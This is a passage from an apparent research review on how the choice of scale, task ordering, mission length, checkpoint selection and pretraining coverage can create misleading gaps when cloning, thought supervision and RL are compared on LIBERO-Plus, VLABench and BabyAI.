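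Another difference is that the gridworld thoughts revealed the solver's hidden subgoals, while most robot thoughts are reconstructions. Some of these, such as object boxes, only repeat what is already in the image. A network that has learned to find a cup can reach for it without first writing down its position. The robot policies also began with pretrained models that could already recognize many objects, while Hu and Clune trained theirs from scratch.

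The most important difference between the gridworld and the robot tasks may be which part of the task is hard. A gridworld thought is essentially a subtask, one of the kinds of thought that did not help by itself on VLABench. In the gridworld, moving is easy and choosing the next subtask is hard. In many of the robot tasks, such as putting a visible carrot on a plate, the next step is obvious and the hard part is moving the arm precisely. The block-pushing experiment is closer to the gridworld in this respect, because a separate policy handles the movement and the language model only has to choose the next instruction.

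## What a growing gap between methods can show

Hu and Clune report that Thought Cloning has a higher success rate than behavioral cloning, and that its advantage grows as test missions get further from the training distribution. A growing lead can suggest better generalization, while a constant lead might only mean that one policy is better at everything. But whether a lead grows also depends on how researchers order the tasks and measure the gap. Ordinary choices about either can make the lead grow even when two methods generalize equally well.

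### Ways of ordering test tasks

The most literal measure of distance is rarity, meaning how often the training generator would produce a task like the test task. Hu and Clune estimated this by drawing missions from BabyAI's generator and counting how many were as hard as the test missions. This works only when the generator is a program that researchers can run again, so it can't be used for the web pages and robot recordings that a pretrained model learned from. Rare tasks can also be trivial, such as a mission whose target happens to be right in front of the agent.

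Solution length and mission complexity, the two BabyAI scales, measure difficulty more than novelty. A changed rule can make a task new without making it harder, as when the actions in Sokoban are renamed. Lin and colleagues tested changed instructions and harder puzzles separately, and found that varied prompts helped mainly with changed instructions. A single scale from "near" to "far" would have hidden this difference.

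Robot researchers also often test each kind of change separately, or count how many changes apply at once. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined pairs of changes, and the policy they tested typically did worse than multiplying the separate effects would predict. For example, if one change preserved 80% of a policy's successes and another preserved 50% (invented figures), multiplying would predict that 40% survive both.

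### How LIBERO-Plus and VLABench are built

LIBERO-Plus starts from the 40 test tasks of LIBERO, which are grouped into four suites. Fei and colleagues altered seven things: the layout of objects, the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures and the image quality. For example, they moved the camera up to twice as far away, and they used a language model to rewrite "push the plate to the front of the stove" so that the plate became a "flat surface used for holding food". The goal of each task stays the same, so the benchmark includes no rule changes.

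Software generated 500 variants for each suite and each kind of change, or 14,000 in all. Fei and colleagues removed the variants that all or most of their baseline models could solve, then balanced the rest, which left 10,030.

They also sorted the variants into five difficulty levels by running four models on them, with level 1 for variants that all four solved and level 5 for those that none solved. These levels can't serve as a measure of distance from training. If the four models are scored on the same attempts used for sorting, a new policy can't beat them at level 1 or lose to them at level 5, so any lead it has will tend to grow with the level, however it was trained. Running the four models again would weaken this effect but not remove it. Ordering the variants by camera angle or strength of blur would avoid the problem.

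VLABench focuses more on meaning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built it from 100 task categories and more than 2,000 objects. The target objects and containers change between attempts, according to *VLABench* (2025), the supplement to the conference version. One track resembles the training data. The others introduce new object categories, require common sense, phrase the instruction indirectly or change the textures. A progress score gives partial credit for completing only some of the steps. The tracks have no natural order, since an unfamiliar texture is neither closer to the training data nor further from it than an indirect instruction.

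### Points, ratios and log-odds

In a hypothetical example, a change in the task lowers method A's success rate from 98% to 60% and method B's from 90% to 40%.

| Measure of A's lead | Familiar tasks | Changed tasks | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success | 8 points | 20 points | Grows |
| A's successes divided by B's | 1.09 | 1.5 | Grows |
| B's failures divided by A's | 5 | 1.5 | Shrinks |
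| Difference in log-odds | 1.7 | 0.8 | Shrinks |

The *log-odds* of a success rate p is ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 3.9 at 98%. It accounts for how hard the last few points before 100% are to gain. Method B's log-odds fell by 2.6. The same fall would have taken method A from 98% to 78%, but A dropped to 60%, so on this scale the change hurt A, the better method, more than B.

No scale is correct for every purpose. Percentage points are the relevant measure for someone who has to clean up after failed attempts. To claim that one method generalizes better, a report has to specify what results would have shown the two generalizing equally well. Comparing percentage points assumes that both methods would then have lost the same number of points, which is implausible when one of them starts near 100%.

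The choice of scale affects how published results are interpreted. In the simulated-arm experiment by Liu and colleagues, RL led SFT by 16 points under the training conditions. The lead was larger in seven of the 15 changed tests when measured in points, but in only two when measured in log-odds. Those two were the unusual starting pose and the object that jumped during the attempt, where the lead was 46 points. RL's lead grew on both scales in these two tests. For unseen objects, it grew from 16 to 26 points but shrank from 1.4 to 1.1 in log-odds.

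Thought supervision does less well on this test. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* reports ERVLA's success on each VLABench track with and without thoughts in training:

| Track | Without thoughts | With thoughts | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 52.6% | 69.7% | 17.1 | 0.73 |
| New categories | 34.8% | 47.0% | 12.2 | 0.51 |
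| Common sense | 38.8% | 44.0% | 5.2 | 0.21 |
| Indirect instructions | 44.2% | 58.0% | 13.8 | 0.56 |
| New textures | 34.0% | 47.4% | 13.4 | 0.56 |

Thoughts helped on every track, but most on the familiar one, by either measure. The progress scores show the same pattern. For LIBERO-Plus, the paper gives no matching figures for the unaltered tasks, so the 16-point gain there could be larger or smaller than the gain on familiar tasks.

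### More steps, more chances to fail

Longer missions create a growing gap in an even simpler way. Suppose that every step carries a small, constant risk of a mistake that ruins the mission. If a policy gets through each step with probability r, it completes a mission of T steps with probability r^T. Take two invented policies, with r = 0.9995 and r = 0.999:

| Steps | r = 0.9995 | r = 0.999 | Gap |
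|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.1% | 90.5% | 5 points |
| 500 | 77.9% | 60.6% | 17 points |
| 1,400 | 49.7% | 24.6% | 25 points |
| 5,000 | 8.2% | 0.7% | 8 points |

Neither policy gets worse at handling a step as the missions grow longer, so the two don't differ in generalization. The gap between their success rates still widens, then closes once both nearly always fail. Log-odds don't correct for this, because the gap on that scale also rises slightly, from 0.72 at 100 steps to 0.83 at 500. Comparing failure rates per step does correct for it. This rate is roughly −ln(p)/T for a success rate p over T steps, and in this example it is twice as high for the second policy at every length.

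The same calculation gives a rough benchmark for Thought Cloning. On ordinary missions, which take the solver 84 steps on average, it succeeded 96.2% of the time and behavioral cloning 91.2%. If each policy's failure rate per step stayed the same, they would succeed on about 81% and 61% of 450-step missions. The lead would grow from 5 points to 20 without any advantage in generalization. The estimate is crude, because BabyAI agents can recover from many mistakes and because it assumes every ordinary mission has the average length. Still, one should expect the lead to widen on long missions by default.

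Complex missions also tend to be long, so Hu and Clune's other scale has the same problem. A better test would compare missions that take the solver equally long but differ in complexity. Hu and Clune grouped missions by both scales when they measured how often the agent announced its actions in its thoughts, but they did not report success rates that way.

### Floors and ceilings

Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so gaps between methods shrink near either limit. Zhang and colleagues found that many VLABench scores were close to zero, which made it hard to tell how much pretraining had helped.

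Floors also distort comparisons of how far each policy falls. When Fei and colleagues moved the camera, UniVLA dropped by 91 points, from 95.2% to 4.3%, while OpenVLA dropped by 75, from 76.5% to 1.1%. OpenVLA could not have dropped by more than 76.5 points, and it ended up lower than UniVLA, so its smaller drop doesn't make it more robust.

At the other end of the scale, a policy tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) completed all 500 attempts in one LIBERO suite and 488 of 500 in another. On the LIBERO-Plus versions of those suites, its success rates were 83% and 75%. The apparent difference between the suites grew from 2 points to 8, but we can't tell how large it was originally because one of the scores was perfect. Converting to log-odds doesn't help, since the log-odds of a perfect score are infinite. Measuring the original difference would require harder familiar tasks or many more attempts.

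### Choosing a checkpoint and repeating the training

Choosing among saved versions of a policy by test score can produce a growing gap between methods from noise alone. If ten versions all truly succeed on 50% of changed tasks and each gets 100 attempts, the best will score about 58% on average. On familiar tasks where all ten truly succeed 98% of the time, the best can score at most 100%. Picking the best version for each test therefore adds about 8 points on the changed tasks and at most 2 on the familiar ones. If the rival method has only one saved version, it will appear to fall further behind as tasks become less familiar.

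Validation loss is a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint, since policies often keep improving after it starts to rise. Stopping at a fixed number of updates can also mislead, because SFT's scores on other subjects may dip before they recover. It is safer to choose the checkpoint by rollouts on a separate set of changed tasks and then use it in every test. *ΔWAM* (2026) took the second of these steps, using a single checkpoint that succeeded on 98.2% of LIBERO tasks and 87.8% of LIBERO-Plus variants.

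Showing that a gap grows also takes more data than showing that it exists, because it requires estimating four success rates instead of two. In the invented example where the lead grew from 8 to 20 points, 100 attempts per condition would give the 12-point growth a standard error of almost 8 points. With 1,000 attempts, the standard error would be 2.4 points. Hu and Clune used 1,024 test missions and five training runs, and found a significant lead at every difficulty level. But their significance tests compare the two methods within one level, and showing that the lead grows would require comparing the leads at different levels.

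Running both policies on the same tasks makes a comparison more precise, because one can ignore the tasks on which they agree. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks this way to test a method called JAM on two pretrained models. With the first model, when the camera changed, JAM alone succeeded on 71 tasks and the baseline alone on nine. With the second, the counts for camera changes were 31 and 28, and JAM's main advantage came when the robot's starting state changed. The kind of change that favors a method can therefore depend on the pretrained model it is used with.

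More test tasks don't make up for too few training runs. Liu and colleagues trained each policy three times, and on one vision test SFT's success rate had a standard deviation of 8 points across runs. That much variation matters for most of their comparisons, but not for the 46-point leads.

### Whether a task is new to the policy

"Unseen" usually means absent from the fine-tuning data. The web images and nearly a million robot recordings used to pretrain a model may include many similar objects, kitchens and camera angles. If two policies start from different pretrained models, one may perform better after a change only because its pretraining data already included that change.

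Fei and colleagues showed how much the coverage of earlier training data can matter. They trained a cloned policy further on about 20,000 altered demonstrations, with camera angles 5 degrees from those in the test. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The camera test was the same, but it was no longer far from what the policy had been trained on. The new data included no changes to the robot's starting pose, and success under those changes rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

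How far a test is from training also depends on which inputs a policy uses. Rewording the instructions hurt most of the models in that study surprisingly little, but this doesn't show that they understood the language. One of the strongest policies did about as well as before on one suite when Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, because the policies usually went for the original object. Rewording changes nothing for a policy that ignores its instructions, so a method that teaches a policy to read them could even look less robust on a rewording test.

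### Gains that hold on any scale

If two methods swap ranks, the result doesn't depend on the scale, because any sensible measure ranks 60% above 40%. The half-trained PPO policy of Poyarkov and colleagues trailed SFT on familiar tasks but led it in execution. This reversal is better evidence that RL helps with execution than any widening lead, although it comes from only one or two training runs.

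Lin and colleagues' results show a similar reversal with Llama but not with Qwen. With Llama, RL trailed the best form of SFT on ordinary card hands, at 92% against 97%, but led on five-card hands, at 37% against 23%. With Qwen, SFT led on both.

Comparing two methods that start level also avoids the problem, because the initial gap is then zero on every scale. LIBERO-Plus contains one such pair. RIPT-VLA, which adds RL to the design of OpenVLA-OFT, succeeds on 97.5% of the original tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT, which learns by SFT, succeeds on 97.1%. On the altered tasks, RIPT-VLA reaches 68.4% and OpenVLA-OFT 69.6%, so RL gave no visible advantage. RL also didn't help with changed starting poses (31.2% against 31.9%), although it led by 46 points on the same kind of change in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

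The starting policy may explain the conflict. RIPT-VLA's training discards any situation in which all the attempts earned the same reward, so a policy that rarely fails has little to learn from. PPO also gained little in execution when Poyarkov and colleagues started it from a finished SFT policy. Liu and colleagues instead began RL from a lightly trained policy, which failed often and in many ways. The benefit for execution seems to depend more on how much varied practice RL gets than on the use of a reward.

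### Conditions for a fair comparison

A study comparing cloning, thought supervision and RL would need to hold constant the situations met in training, the information about the demonstrator's plan, the tuning effort and the source of the demonstrations. Existing comparisons have let these vary.

An experiment could start with one pretrained model and train six policies from it, using cloning, DAgger and RL, each with and without thoughts. Comparing them would separate the value of practice from the value of a reward and show whether practice makes thought supervision unnecessary. A seventh policy, trained on arbitrary codes in place of thoughts, would test the role of language.

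A comparison can't give both methods equal budgets of every kind, because behavioral cloning uses expert demonstrations while RL uses attempts at the task. In one language-model study, the gap nearly closed when supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was given as many examples as RL had attempts, so the measured gap can depend on which budgets are matched. Plotting success against expert time, and separately against total computation, would let readers compare the methods by whichever resource is scarcer for them.

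The researchers would set the order of the test tasks before seeing any results, and would not base it on where the models fail. They would also compare policies that succeed equally often on familiar tasks, ideally around 80% or 90% of the time, because scores near 0% or 100% can hide a difference. Stopping the stronger method early to match the weaker one may leave the stronger one half-trained, so they would need to report the fully trained versions as well.
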